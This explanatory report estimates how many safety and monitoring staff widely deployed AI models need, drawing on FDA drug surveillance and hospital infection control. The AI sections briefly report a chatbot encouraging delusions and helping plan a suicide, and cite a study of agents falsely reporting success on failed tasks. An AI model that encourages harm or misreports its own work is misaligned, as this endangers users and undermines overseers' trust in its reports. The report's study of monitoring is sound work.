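# How large should the safety and monitoring staff for widely deployed AI models be?

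## What monitoring staff do and how their number can be worked out

Post-release monitoring means finding the harm a product does once people are using it, and responding to that harm. Drug regulators monitor medicines this way, and hospitals monitor infections. Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT monitor for conversations in which, for example, a user plans an attack or the model encourages a delusion. The people and tools that do this work make up a monitoring function.

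Staff at an AI company with hundreds of millions of users cannot read every conversation. Software does most of the monitoring, and staff review the small share that the software or a user flags. The number of staff needed therefore depends on how common the harm is, how well the software detects it, how long each case takes to review, and how much delay and missed harm the company will accept or the law allows.

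### From detection to action

Suppose a ChatGPT user describes, over several evenings, a wish to hurt a former colleague. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the steps the company would take in such a case.

Automated systems scan what users write and flag conversations that may be harmful. They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match uploads against known material. On many platforms, users also flag content. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how moderators on the discussion site Reddit work through a queue filled by user reports and a rule-based filter, because no moderator could find every bad post in a large community by browsing. A private chat with an AI model usually has no bystander to report it, so an AI company has to rely more on its automated systems.

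Detection needs staff because people decide what the detectors look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material while the chatbot was offering to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. The company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress, and it did not see the scale of the problem. More staff to review flagged conversations would have made little difference, since these conversations were not being flagged. AI can now widen the search. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that go through millions of conversations and diagnose faults in the model's behaviour, including some that users apparently did not notice. Staff still have to check a share of those diagnoses and decide what to do about them.

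The next step is triage, which means sorting flags so that reviewers see the most serious or most likely ones first. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe a simulator that Facebook built to test such choices before making them. One scoring rule they tried ranks each case by the estimated probability that it will escalate plus a term that grows with its time in the queue. Giving more weight to waiting time meant that fewer cases overran their deadline, but urgent ones waited longer. This trade-off matters more the less spare time a team has. A short-staffed team with no good ranking may leave a death threat waiting behind a hundred jokes flagged by mistake.

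In human review, a person then reads the case and decides what it is. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. They may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation. With too few reviewers, a backlog builds up or each case gets less attention than it needs. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

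The last task is to act on what monitoring finds. OpenAI can close the user's account, and it notifies the police when it judges that a threat to others is imminent and credible. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "a small team" that reviews users who plan to harm others and has authority to ban accounts. Appeals and the deeper investigations that OpenAI reserves for a limited subset of cases also take staff time. A staff shortage at this stage is the most awkward kind, because the harm continues while the company knows about it.

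### Exposure ratios, workload estimates and performance targets

The simplest way to set a staffing number is to use an exposure ratio, which is the number of staff per unit of what they monitor, such as hospital beds, workers, banks or users. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or one reviewer per four million monthly posts. An outsider can check a ratio like this with two public numbers. But the ratio doesn't account for how dangerous the posts are or how well the software filters them, so one that suits one company could be far too low for another of the same size.

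A workload estimate starts from the cases themselves:

staff = cases per week × hours per case ÷ productive hours per person per week

If a detector raises 10,000 flags a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, the work takes 2,500 hours a week. At 30 productive hours per reviewer per week, that requires about 83 full-time equivalents, where two people each working half-time count as one. WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*, applies the same logic to health workers, setting a time standard for each activity in a job and using those standards to calculate the staff needed. Businesses had long used this method when the health sector adopted it in the late 1990s.

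Both time figures may be wrong. If a case takes 20 minutes instead of 15, the number of staff needed rises from 83 to 111. Productive hours are also fewer than paid hours, and Makhijani and colleagues describe measuring them as a key challenge: Facebook has to estimate inactive time from signs such as a still mouse and keyboard. Better tools can reduce the number of staff needed. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes grouping near-identical posts for review, and pointing reviewers to the part of a video that may break the rules so they don't have to watch all of it.

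The larger weakness is that the number of cases depends on how sensitive the company makes its detector. A less sensitive detector produces fewer flags, so the formula gives a smaller staff even though the harm has not changed. A workload estimate shows how many people are needed to read the flags, but it does not show whether the flags contain most of the harm.

Staffing can also be worked out from a performance target, such as a maximum delay or a maximum miss rate (the share of real harms that the monitoring function does not find). Facebook's review system, for example, has agreed upper limits on how long a job may take from entering the queue to a decision. Targets for missed harm are harder to apply because the detector does not flag the harms it misses. The company has to estimate the miss rate separately, for instance by having people read a random sample of all conversations, as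 clinicians did with 600 out of 20,000 in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot. The workload formula is still needed to calculate the number of staff, but the number of cases they must review comes from the target rather than from how many staff are available.

### Why rare harms swamp reviewers

If 100 of the 1,000,000 conversations in a week are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on only 0.5% of the rest will flag 90 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. That makes about 5,090 flags in all, so the detector's precision (the share of flags that turn out to be real harms) is below 2%.

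If the reviewers can read only 1,000 of the flags, in no particular order, they will find about 18 of the 100 harmful conversations, even if they recognise every one they read. This raises the miss rate from 10% for the detector alone to 82% for the detector and reviewers together.

At 15 minutes a flag, reading 1,000 flags takes a little over eight full-time reviewers, and reading all 5,090 takes about 42. To find 80 of the 100 harmful conversations, the company would have to read roughly 4,520 flags and employ about 38 reviewers. Staff numbers matter a great deal here, but so does the false-alarm rate. Halving it to 0.25% would let the same eight reviewers find about 35 harmful conversations instead of 18. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% instead would add only two to the 18.

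The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of conversations that are harmful, TPR the share of harmful ones that the detector flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = TPR × π ÷ (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless FPR is tiny too. The same problem occurs in computer security. Axelsson (2000) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins. Teaching slides from UBC (2012) give an example: a million log records a day, one or two intrusions that leave about ten records each, and one security officer. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the officer would get about a thousand false alarms a day.

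Recent AI detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when bad material is rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' output. On one category, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases with a precision of 82% when half of the test material was bad. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the good material, so its precision would drop to about 19% if only 5% of the material were bad. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for spotting invented references in scientific papers, puts the precision of GPT-5.1 at 4% when 2% of references are invented, or about 24 false alarms for each real catch. The best tool in the comparison still raised four or five false alarms per catch at realistic rates of invented references. A benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad cases is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers are needed to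 check a detector's flags.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. It adds that experts who checked such errors typically found borderline material. Borderline cases probably take longer to judge, which would make the burden on reviewers heavier than a simple count suggests.

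Good ranking can help reviewers find many more failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that report success on tasks they have failed. If reviewers read the 10% of runs that a small purpose-built detector ranked highest, they would find 72% of these failures. If the strongest general-purpose AI judge did the ranking, they would find 13%, barely more than the 10% expected from a random sample. However, the reported figures imply that these failures were fairly common, occurring in about 7% of runs, compared with 0.01% of conversations in the example above. Even so, half of the detector's top-ranked runs were false alarms.

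### Why delay climbs steeply

The 83 reviewers in the workload example have 2,490 productive hours a week between them for 2,500 hours of work, so they would fall about 40 cases further behind each week. An 84th reviewer would give the team enough total hours, but the team would be busy more than 99% of the time, and queues grow long when there is so little spare capacity.

Utilisation is the share of available time that reviewers spend on cases. In the simplest queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and randomly varying handling times, the average time from arrival to decision equals the average handling time divided by (1 − utilisation). If handling takes 15 minutes on average, a decision takes an average of 75 minutes at 80% utilisation, two and a half hours at 90%, five hours at 95% and 25 hours of working time at 99%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the delay with only about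 6% more work. Delays grow this quickly because cases arrive in clumps. Reviewers can't recover idle time from a quiet morning, and a team with almost no slack takes a very long time to clear the backlog from a busy afternoon. More variable arrivals or handling times lengthen the delay further.

Large teams that share one queue do better than this at the same utilisation, because somebody soon becomes free. But review teams rarely share one queue. Facebook divides its jobs by language, region and type of violation, and reviewers can take only the jobs that match their skills, so a company with thousands of reviewers may have very few for one kind of threat in one language.

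Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one of three queues to a different review centre. Total reviewer time stayed at 1,660 hours, while the work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround from 189 seconds to 1,343. Spare time shrank by a factor of about eight and delay grew by a factor of seven, close to what the simple formula predicts. Facebook disguised some of the paper's figures and says its plots show only the direction of effects. The company built a simulator because textbook assumptions don't hold in real review work, where arrival rates shift and capacity does not always match demand.

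A company can avoid the backlog by letting fewer cases into the queue, a choice that Lykouris and Weng analyse. In their model, reviewers never see posts that the software keeps out of the queue, and each post it admits delays the others. Their rule admits a post when the expected loss from leaving the decision to software outweighs the added delay, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. The threshold for admission therefore rises as the queue grows. In their simulations, this rule outperformed those that ignored congestion. Leaving cases out also gives the software fewer reviewers' decisions to learn from, so too few reviewers can mean a worse detector later.

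### Why the link between staffing and harm is hard to measure

This modelling is needed because simply comparing harm at organisations with more and fewer monitoring staff is misleading, for two reasons.

Comparing staff numbers with harm across services doesn't show how much harm reviewers prevent, because managers assign more reviewers where there is more harm. Suppose that one service has 200 harmful events a month and another has 100, and that the company assigns 20 reviewers to the first and five to the second. Harm is higher where there are more reviewers, which could be misread as evidence that reviewers are useless or even harmful. The reviewers may be preventing many harmful events, but the comparison doesn't show how many the first service would have had with only five reviewers.

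More staff also record more of the harm that exists. Epidemiologists call this surveillance bias, which Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023) define in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* as a difference in the frequency of a condition that comes from how people detect it and not from the actual risk. If new reviewers cut the real number of harmful events from 100 to 80 and the miss rate from 80% to 40%, the recorded number rises from 20 to 48. A company that judged its monitoring by recorded incidents would conclude that the reviewers had failed, and would see an apparent improvement if it dismissed them.

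Both effects can appear in the same data. *Beyond the operating room*, a systematic review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits had higher recorded infection rates. It also found two studies in which infections fell slightly with each further year of surveillance, and one that found no such link. The reviewers think that feedback to surgeons lowers real infections while better case-finding raises the recorded count, and that this distortion fades over time.

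A natural experiment avoids the first problem by using a change in staffing made for reasons unrelated to the harm under study, such as an office closure to save rent or a government-wide hiring freeze. Researchers can compare outcomes where staffing changed with outcomes over the same period where it did not. If outcomes in the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand, a gap that opens afterwards is probably the effect of the staffing change. Such events are uncommon, and they can bring other changes, as when an agency also loses its most experienced people in a closure.

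Even a perfect natural experiment is subject to surveillance bias if it measures harm only by what the monitoring staff recorded. Harm has to be measured independently of those records, using deaths, bank failures, or a count by people whose number and methods stayed the same throughout.

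## Drug safety at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors every prescription drug on sale in the United States for harm, and some proposals for regulating AI take its system as a model. The office that leads this work had 193 staff in September 2009, up from 114 two years earlier. No formula tied the size of the staff to the number of people taking the drugs or the number of reactions reported. Reports have since grown to more than two million a year, and the FDA relies on statistical screening to process them.

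### How FDA finds a harmful drug

Trials before approval involve far fewer patients than will eventually take the drug. They are usually short and may leave out elderly people, pregnant women and people with other illnesses. *Drug Safety* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists these limits among the reasons FDA needs other evidence once a drug is on sale.

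Suppose a man taking a new arthritis drug develops liver failure. He or his doctor can report it to FDA, but neither has to. If either of them tells the manufacturer, it must forward the report to FDA, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not on the drug's label. The report goes into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, a database. FDA's *Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology 2023 Annual Report* puts the year's total at 2,160,304 reports. Just over 1.3 million of them described serious reactions that were not on the label.

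Software searches the database for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected. A safety reviewer then reads the reports behind a suspicious pair, checks the medical literature and judges whether the drug is a plausible cause. FDA calls a possible link a safety signal, and its drug centre opened 206 in 2023.

Adverse event reports alone rarely establish whether a drug caused the harm, so FDA's epidemiologists can also look for a link in Sentinel, a network of insurance and health records, by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. According to FDA's *Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology 2022 Annual Report* (2023), Sentinel held current data on more than 63 million patients, and the office used it in 70 product assessments in 2022.

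If the evidence supports the link, the FDA can order a change to the label, warn doctors and patients, or restrict how doctors prescribe the drug. It can also withdraw its approval, though it rarely does. In 2009 the Office of New Drugs, which also approves drugs, made these decisions, and the surveillance office mostly advised on them.

### Working out a reporting ratio

The simplest screening statistic is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how often a reaction turns up in reports about one drug with how often it turns up in reports about all the others:

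ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose the database holds 2,000 reports about the arthritis drug, and 40 of them, or 2%, mention liver failure. It also holds a million reports about other drugs, and 5,000 of those, or 0.5%, mention liver failure. The ratio is 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4. If the arthritis drug were like the rest, about 10 of its reports would mention liver failure, rather than 40.

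A common rule of thumb flags a pair when it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least two, and a statistically significant result on a standard test. The minimum count matters because a single case of liver failure would also give a drug with only 50 reports a ratio of 4. The FDA has long used a more elaborate version that moves a ratio closer to 1 when it is based on few reports.

A ratio of 4 does not mean the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. The 40 cases could have come from ten thousand users or ten million, and nobody knows how many cases went unreported. News coverage of a suspected reaction can also prompt doctors to report it more often.

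Screening works best for rare and striking reactions. GAO describes adverse event reports as ineffective for linking drugs to common events such as heart attacks. Suppose 1% of older patients who take a painkiller would have a heart attack each year anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. Among 100,000 patients, that is 500 extra heart attacks a year, but each doctor has little reason to suspect the painkiller because heart attacks are common in elderly patients. Adding reviewers would not help much, because doctors would not file the reports the reviewers needed.

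### Fees, a new law and a headcount

Congress and the drug industry have both funded FDA's drug safety staff. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to FDA, and FDA commits to deadlines for deciding on their applications. FDA and the industry renegotiate the terms every five years, and Congress then renews the law. The fees originally paid only for reviewing new drugs. In 2002 Congress extended them to some safety work on drugs already approved, and in 2007 it extended them to more of that work.

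By 2006, the FDA's surveillance office was much smaller than its Office of New Drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Safety Still Seen as Lagging*, reporting on a GAO review released that year, lists 106 employees in the surveillance office and 715 in the Office of New Drugs. GAO later put their funding for fiscal year 2006 at about $31 million and $115 million, respectively.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency more money and more work. FDA could now require safety studies and risk-management plans from companies and fine those that failed to comply. The act also required it to screen its database every two weeks and build what became Sentinel. The surveillance office's funding had risen to about $71 million by fiscal year 2008, and its staff grew from 114 at the start of that year to 193 in September 2009.

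A contractor estimated the office's workload only after the funding was settled. In December 2008, fifteen months after the law passed, it calculated that the office would need 453 full-time equivalents by 2011. FDA had capped the office at 211 for 2009, and the office's director did not know whether the agency planned to raise the cap the following year. The contractor acknowledged that its estimate was not statistically valid because it relied on the agency's own projections, and noted that the office had no consistent way of recording its workload.

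Pink Sheet's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace* quotes the office's director, Gerald Dal Pan, on a fourfold rise in reports between 2004 and 2014. Most of the increase came from more reporting by industry, though Dal Pan said the exact reason was unknown.

| Date | Surveillance office staff | Reports received in the year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | – | under 300,000 | Pink Sheet |
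| GAO review of 2006 | 106 | – | Los Angeles Times |
| Start of fiscal year 2008 | 114 | about 520,000 (implied by GAO's figures) | GAO |
| September 2009 | 193 | – | GAO |
| 2014 | – | just over 1.2 million | Pink Sheet |
| 2022 | – | 2,340,415 | FDA |
| 2023 | – | 2,160,304 | FDA |

FDA's recent hiring figures cover whole centres, so they do not show how much the office has grown since 2009. In the mid-2000s, the office had about one employee for every 2,800 reports. To keep that ratio, it would have had to grow enormously, to more than 760 people in 2023, far more than even the contractor's 453.

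The office's headcount also leaves out people who monitor drugs elsewhere in the agency. A 2004 time study found that the surveillance office spent about 91% of its working time on drugs already on sale, while the Office of New Drugs, which approves drugs, spent about 11%. If those shares still held in 2009, the surveillance office had roughly 176 full-time equivalents monitoring drugs on sale and the Office of New Drugs had roughly 102, more than a third of the total.

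### How reports outgrew the people reading them

Because of screening, the number of staff does not have to grow with the number of reports. Software can calculate a ratio as easily from two million reports as from 300,000. In 2009, each additional electronic report cost FDA about $12 to process. Reviewers' work depends more on how many signals they pursue, and in 2023 there was about one new signal for every 10,500 reports.

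The threshold for a signal therefore strongly affects the workload, as it does for the detectors described earlier. With 3,000 drugs and 1,000 possible reactions, there are three million drug-reaction pairs to test. If one pair in a thousand crossed the threshold by chance, reviewers would have 3,000 false leads. A stricter threshold would remove most of these but delay or miss some real reactions.

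By 2009, FDA's reviewers were no longer reading every report because, they told GAO, there were too many. Each received an average of about 44 a day, and for some drugs as many as 200. At 44 a day, a reviewer who did no other work would have about 11 minutes per report in an eight-hour day. Reviewers spent most of their time on requests from the Office of New Drugs, which left less for investigating problems that nobody had asked about yet.

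Reading every report would be expensive but possible. Reading the 2023 reports would take about 350 full-time reviewers, assuming 15 minutes a report and 30 productive hours a week, as we did earlier for flagged conversations. Reading only the reports of serious reactions not listed on the drug's label would take about 210. By relying on screening, FDA mostly loses the detail in the written accounts. In 2009, for example, the database had no field for pregnancy, so a reviewer looking for harm to pregnant women had to read the narratives of reports about women aged 15 to 45.

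Errors also matter more when software does the counting. The patient, the doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same case, and a journal article about it may produce a fourth report. If a drug has 200 reports and one report of liver failure would be normal, those four reports make the ratio of actual to expected reports 4 instead of about 1. FDA used a language-processing tool to find duplicates among all 28 million reports in its database in 2023, and it now checks new reports as they arrive. Drug names caused a similar problem. A manual review cited by GAO found 300,000 names in the database for only about 3,000 drugs.

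A surge of reports about one drug can even hide a problem with another. In the liver failure example, suppose lawsuits over a different drug add 5,000 reports of liver failure. Liver failure's share of the reports on other drugs doubles to about 1%, and the arthritis drug's ratio drops from 4 to about 2, although nothing about the arthritis drug has changed.

People still have to follow up on what the software finds, and the staff shortage in 2009 was clearest in this work. One employee told GAO that some safety issues identified in 2006 were still waiting for a follow-up review. Of the 52 employees GAO interviewed in the two offices, 31 said they could not finish their safety work in a normal week or could do so only with overtime. GAO cautions that these views do not represent all staff. Employees also agreed that the most important issues were resolved, so the interviews are good evidence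 of a backlog but weaker evidence that serious harm was missed.

The FDA can leave many reports unread because it is looking for a drug that harms many people, and it can often recognise one from a fraction of the cases. An AI company looking for one user who is planning an attack cannot rely on a fraction of conversations, because reading similar ones does not make up for missing that user's. Drug surveillance is a closer guide to finding faults that a model repeats across many users, such as a tendency to encourage delusions.

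### Vioxx and the limits of more staff

FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. David Graham, who worked in FDA's drug safety office, later estimated with colleagues in *The Lancet* that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham also told a Senate hearing that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx.

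More staff reading adverse-event reports could have done little to speed up FDA's response to the heart risks of Vioxx. The first strong warning came from a trial in 2000, in which patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. FDA knew the result, but Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and the label did not carry the finding until April 2002. FDA could not order a new label or a further trial at the time, so it had to negotiate. Reports are also a poor way to detect a drug's effect on common events such as heart attacks. More epidemiologists with better data might have helped to settle the argument over the trial sooner.

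The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* describes two sets of hearings that year, one on antidepressants for children and a later one on Vioxx. In both, members of Congress also worried that manufacturers had told FDA and the public too little about risks, and that FDA itself had not been forthcoming enough.

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, to examine the drug safety system. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (released in 2006, published edition 2007), concluded that FDA had too few resources to monitor drugs on sale, which could make it harder to find problems and act on them. It also found that the surveillance office had too little authority. Staff in the Office of New Drugs trusted randomised trials and often regarded the surveillance office's observational data as "soft". The committee did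 not try to establish whether there was a drug safety crisis. The report's finding that the office was short of resources is an expert judgement, and the report does not estimate how much harm the shortage caused.

GAO's review of the same year described similar weaknesses. Safety staff said their recommendations to the Office of New Drugs vanished into a "black hole". California Healthline's *FDA Postmarket Rx Safety Surveillance Insufficient, GAO Finds* reports that FDA had less than $1 million a year for its own drug safety studies between 2002 and 2005, when a single clinical trial could cost $7 million. Companies had completed only about a quarter of the safety studies that FDA requested between 1991 and 2003.

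All of this evidence concerns surveillance, but much of it is about authority and data rather than staff numbers. An office with twice the staff could still have had its warnings ignored. By 2009, after the reforms, 39 of the 52 employees GAO interviewed thought the surveillance office had gained influence. Most of the interviewees who worked in that office still thought the Office of New Drugs had more.

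### Approvals made just before a deadline

The best-known numbers linking FDA's workload to harm concern the staff who approve drugs. Under the fee agreements, FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. Reviewers rushing to meet that deadline might miss risks, so in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues examined whether drugs approved just before the deadline turned out to be more dangerous.

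The study first reported that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or the strongest kind of label warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found errors in the data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five label warnings but replied that many were missing from the FDA's records too.

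Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with so few cases, it can change considerably depending on which warnings are counted. FDA's own count also showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, though the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, insisted in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready. Vioxx was among the drugs that were approved just before a deadline and later had safety problems.

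Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems afterwards. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained data errors and left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After correcting the data and including those variables, they found no robust or significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in the answer. But the objection about confounding is serious, because the drugs that take reviewers right up to a deadline may be the ones whose risks are hardest to judge.

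Even if Carpenter's finding is right, it does not show how many surveillance staff FDA needs. GAO's interviews give more direct evidence of how approval deadlines affect monitoring. Medical reviewers in the Office of New Drugs said they put approval work first because it had deadlines, and could not fully read the safety updates companies sent. In the surveillance office, the staff responsible for medication errors spent about 90% of their time checking proposed names for new drugs, work that also had a deadline, and had little time left to study the errors. FDA responded in 2008 by creating two safety posts in each of the 17 divisions that review new drugs. Because the people in these posts had no approval deadlines, they had protected time for monitoring, which a larger team sharing both jobs might have lost.

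### The losses of 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA, announced job cuts amounting to roughly 18% of FDA's workforce, according to BioCentury's *FDA hit by massive cuts* (2025). Acting commissioner Sara Brenner and a small group drew up the cuts without the directors of FDA's centres. The drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees in fiscal year 2025, after gaining 259 the year before (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). That figure covers the whole centre and does not show how many people left its surveillance office.

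The cuts did damage the last step of monitoring, where FDA warns the public about the dangers it has found. *Thousands of FDA staff fired in latest RIF*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, cites a dismissed employee who said the drug centre's communications office had lost everyone except two people who maintained its websites, leaving nobody to post recall notices or write drug safety warnings.

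BioSpace's *CDER Employees Leave FDA in Droves Amid HHS Overhaul* reports that FDA brought back some of the laid-off staff who negotiate industry fees, and that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. admitted his department had let more than 2,000 people go by mistake. Rebuilding has been slow, and in November *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) described the agency as still refilling its drug and biologics divisions. Officials told GAO in 2009 that a new recruit to the surveillance office could need up to three years before working independently. If that still holds, someone hired at the end of 2026 may not work independently until late 2029.

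The FDA has also lacked stable leadership. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor's resignation took effect on December 4. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that the next acting commissioner is Brenner, who drew up the 2025 cuts.

The cuts could eventually serve as a natural experiment, but FDA lost reviewers, communications staff and senior managers at about the same time, so the effects of each loss would be hard to separate. Counts of new safety signals can't be used to measure harm because of surveillance bias: a smaller staff may find fewer signals even if drugs are no safer. A better test would use insurance records from before and after 2025 to compare how long patients kept taking drugs that proved dangerous.

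### Europe's rule without a number

A 2012 European Union regulation requires every company with a drug on the market to have enough competent, qualified and trained staff for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs in use. National regulators and the European Medicines Agency have a matching duty. The regulation sets no minimum number of staff and no ratio of staff to sales, patients or reports.

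The company must also have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance permanently available. This person, who must live and work in the EU, is responsible for the company's safety system. The regulation requires them to have enough authority to influence how the system works. This requirement addresses the weakness the Institute of Medicine saw at FDA, where the people who found problems had little say over what happened next.

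A requirement for "enough" staff can apply both to a company with two obscure products and to one with hundreds of widely used ones. It also makes understaffing hard to prove, because inspectors have no required number to compare with the company's headcount. They can instead look at results. Companies have 15 days to report serious reactions and, in the EU, 90 days to report others, so a growing number of late reports is evidence of too few people or poor systems. Missed signals are harder to establish in an inspection, because someone has to find the signal first.

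## Infection control staff in hospitals

Hospital infection control, unlike drug safety, has a staffing ratio based on a study of how much harm the staff prevented. In the 1970s, a large American study linked strong infection control programmes, which included at least one infection control nurse for every 250 beds, to about a third fewer infections. The ratio became a standard, and the World Health Organization (WHO) still gives it as a minimum. American specialists now consider it far too low and recommend ratios from one per 100 beds to one per 69.

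Infection control staff, called infection preventionists in American hospitals, look for infections that patients catch in hospital, often from a urinary catheter, a ventilator, a surgical wound or a central line (a tube into a large vein). They search laboratory results and patient records for cases, calculate infection rates and report them to the authorities. They also investigate outbreaks, tour wards, teach hand hygiene and check how other staff sterilise instruments. If three patients on one ward developed central-line infections in a month, a preventionist might watch how the nurses clean the lines and retrain them.

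### How the SENIC study worked

American hospitals set up infection control programmes in the 1960s without good evidence that they worked. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore began the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC), where "nosocomial" means acquired in hospital.

The researchers sent hospitals a questionnaire and sorted them into 16 groups by how actively they looked for and tried to control infections. *Progress report on the evaluation of the efficacy of infection surveillance* (1981) describes the sample of 338 hospitals and 339,044 randomly selected patients, or about 1,000 per hospital. Some patients had entered hospital in 1970 and the rest in 1975 or 1976, so the researchers could compare how infection rates had changed in hospitals with strong and weak programmes.

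SENIC's reviewers identified infections from patients' records instead of relying on the hospitals' own counts. This removes much of the surveillance bias described earlier. Some could remain, because a hospital with an active programme may order more tests and keep fuller notes, so reviewers would find more of its infections. This would make good programmes look less effective than they were. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy* describes a separate study that the SENIC team ran in one hospital to check for this problem.

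The main results came out in 1985. Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*, found that the most effective programmes had four components:

- organised surveillance and control activities
- a trained and effective infection control physician
- one infection control nurse per 250 beds
- a system for telling surgeons the infection rates among their patients

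Programmes with these components reduced infection rates by 32%, after adjustment for other hospital and patient characteristics. In hospitals without effective programmes, the overall rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976. Few hospitals had very effective programmes, so hospitals nationwide were preventing only about 6% of the country's roughly two million hospital infections a year. Haley and colleagues estimated that another 26%, or about 520,000 infections, could be prevented if every hospital adopted a very effective programme.

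The programmes also cost far less than the infections. CDC's *Public Health Focus*, a 1992 review of the evidence, puts their cost at $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, or $243 million for all US hospitals. Hospital infections cost about $4 billion, so a programme paid for itself once it prevented 6% of them. Preventing 32% would have saved nearly $1.3 billion. Hospitals could have spent twice as much on the programmes and still saved money, so cost did not dictate the ratio of one nurse per 250 beds.

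### How much of the 32% came from staffing

The 32% is the effect of a whole programme, so it does not show what a hospital would gain by hiring the nurse alone. The nurse might achieve little without a physician whom other doctors would listen to, or without surgeons who knew their own infection rates. The figure also does not show whether one nurse per 125 beds would have prevented more infections than one per 250.

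The components that mattered also differed between surgical wound, urinary, bloodstream and lung infections. According to the CDC, only 0.2% of hospitals in the mid-1970s had programmes that were effective against all four. Because there were so few, the researchers probably had to calculate the 32% by combining separate estimates for each type of infection.

Hospitals in SENIC chose their own programmes rather than being randomly assigned to them, so one that hired an infection control nurse in 1972 may also have had better managers or more careful surgeons. Comparing each hospital's infection rates in 1970 and 1975–76 accounts for differences between hospitals that stayed the same, but not for other improvements that hospitals made over those years.

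A follow-up survey in 1983 found that hospitals had become considerably more active in surveillance and control, but *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) estimates that the share of infections they prevented had risen only from 6% to 9%. More hospitals had effective programmes against urinary, bloodstream and lung infections, but not against surgical wound infections. The share of hospitals reporting infection rates to individual surgeons had fallen from 19% to 13%. CDC blames the slow progress on gaps in the programmes, including too few nurses, a lack of trained physicians and a lack of reports to surgeons.

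SENIC is therefore good evidence for a well-run programme with adequate staff, and much weaker evidence for the number 250.

### Counting the work at Providence

In the 1980s, hospitals typically reported about one infection control specialist per 250 beds. By the 2010s, the usual benchmark was 0.5 to 1 post per 100 occupied beds, and expert panels had begun to doubt that beds were the right measure. A 2002 report recommended that hospitals also consider the complexity of their services, the kinds of patients they treated and the needs of the local community.

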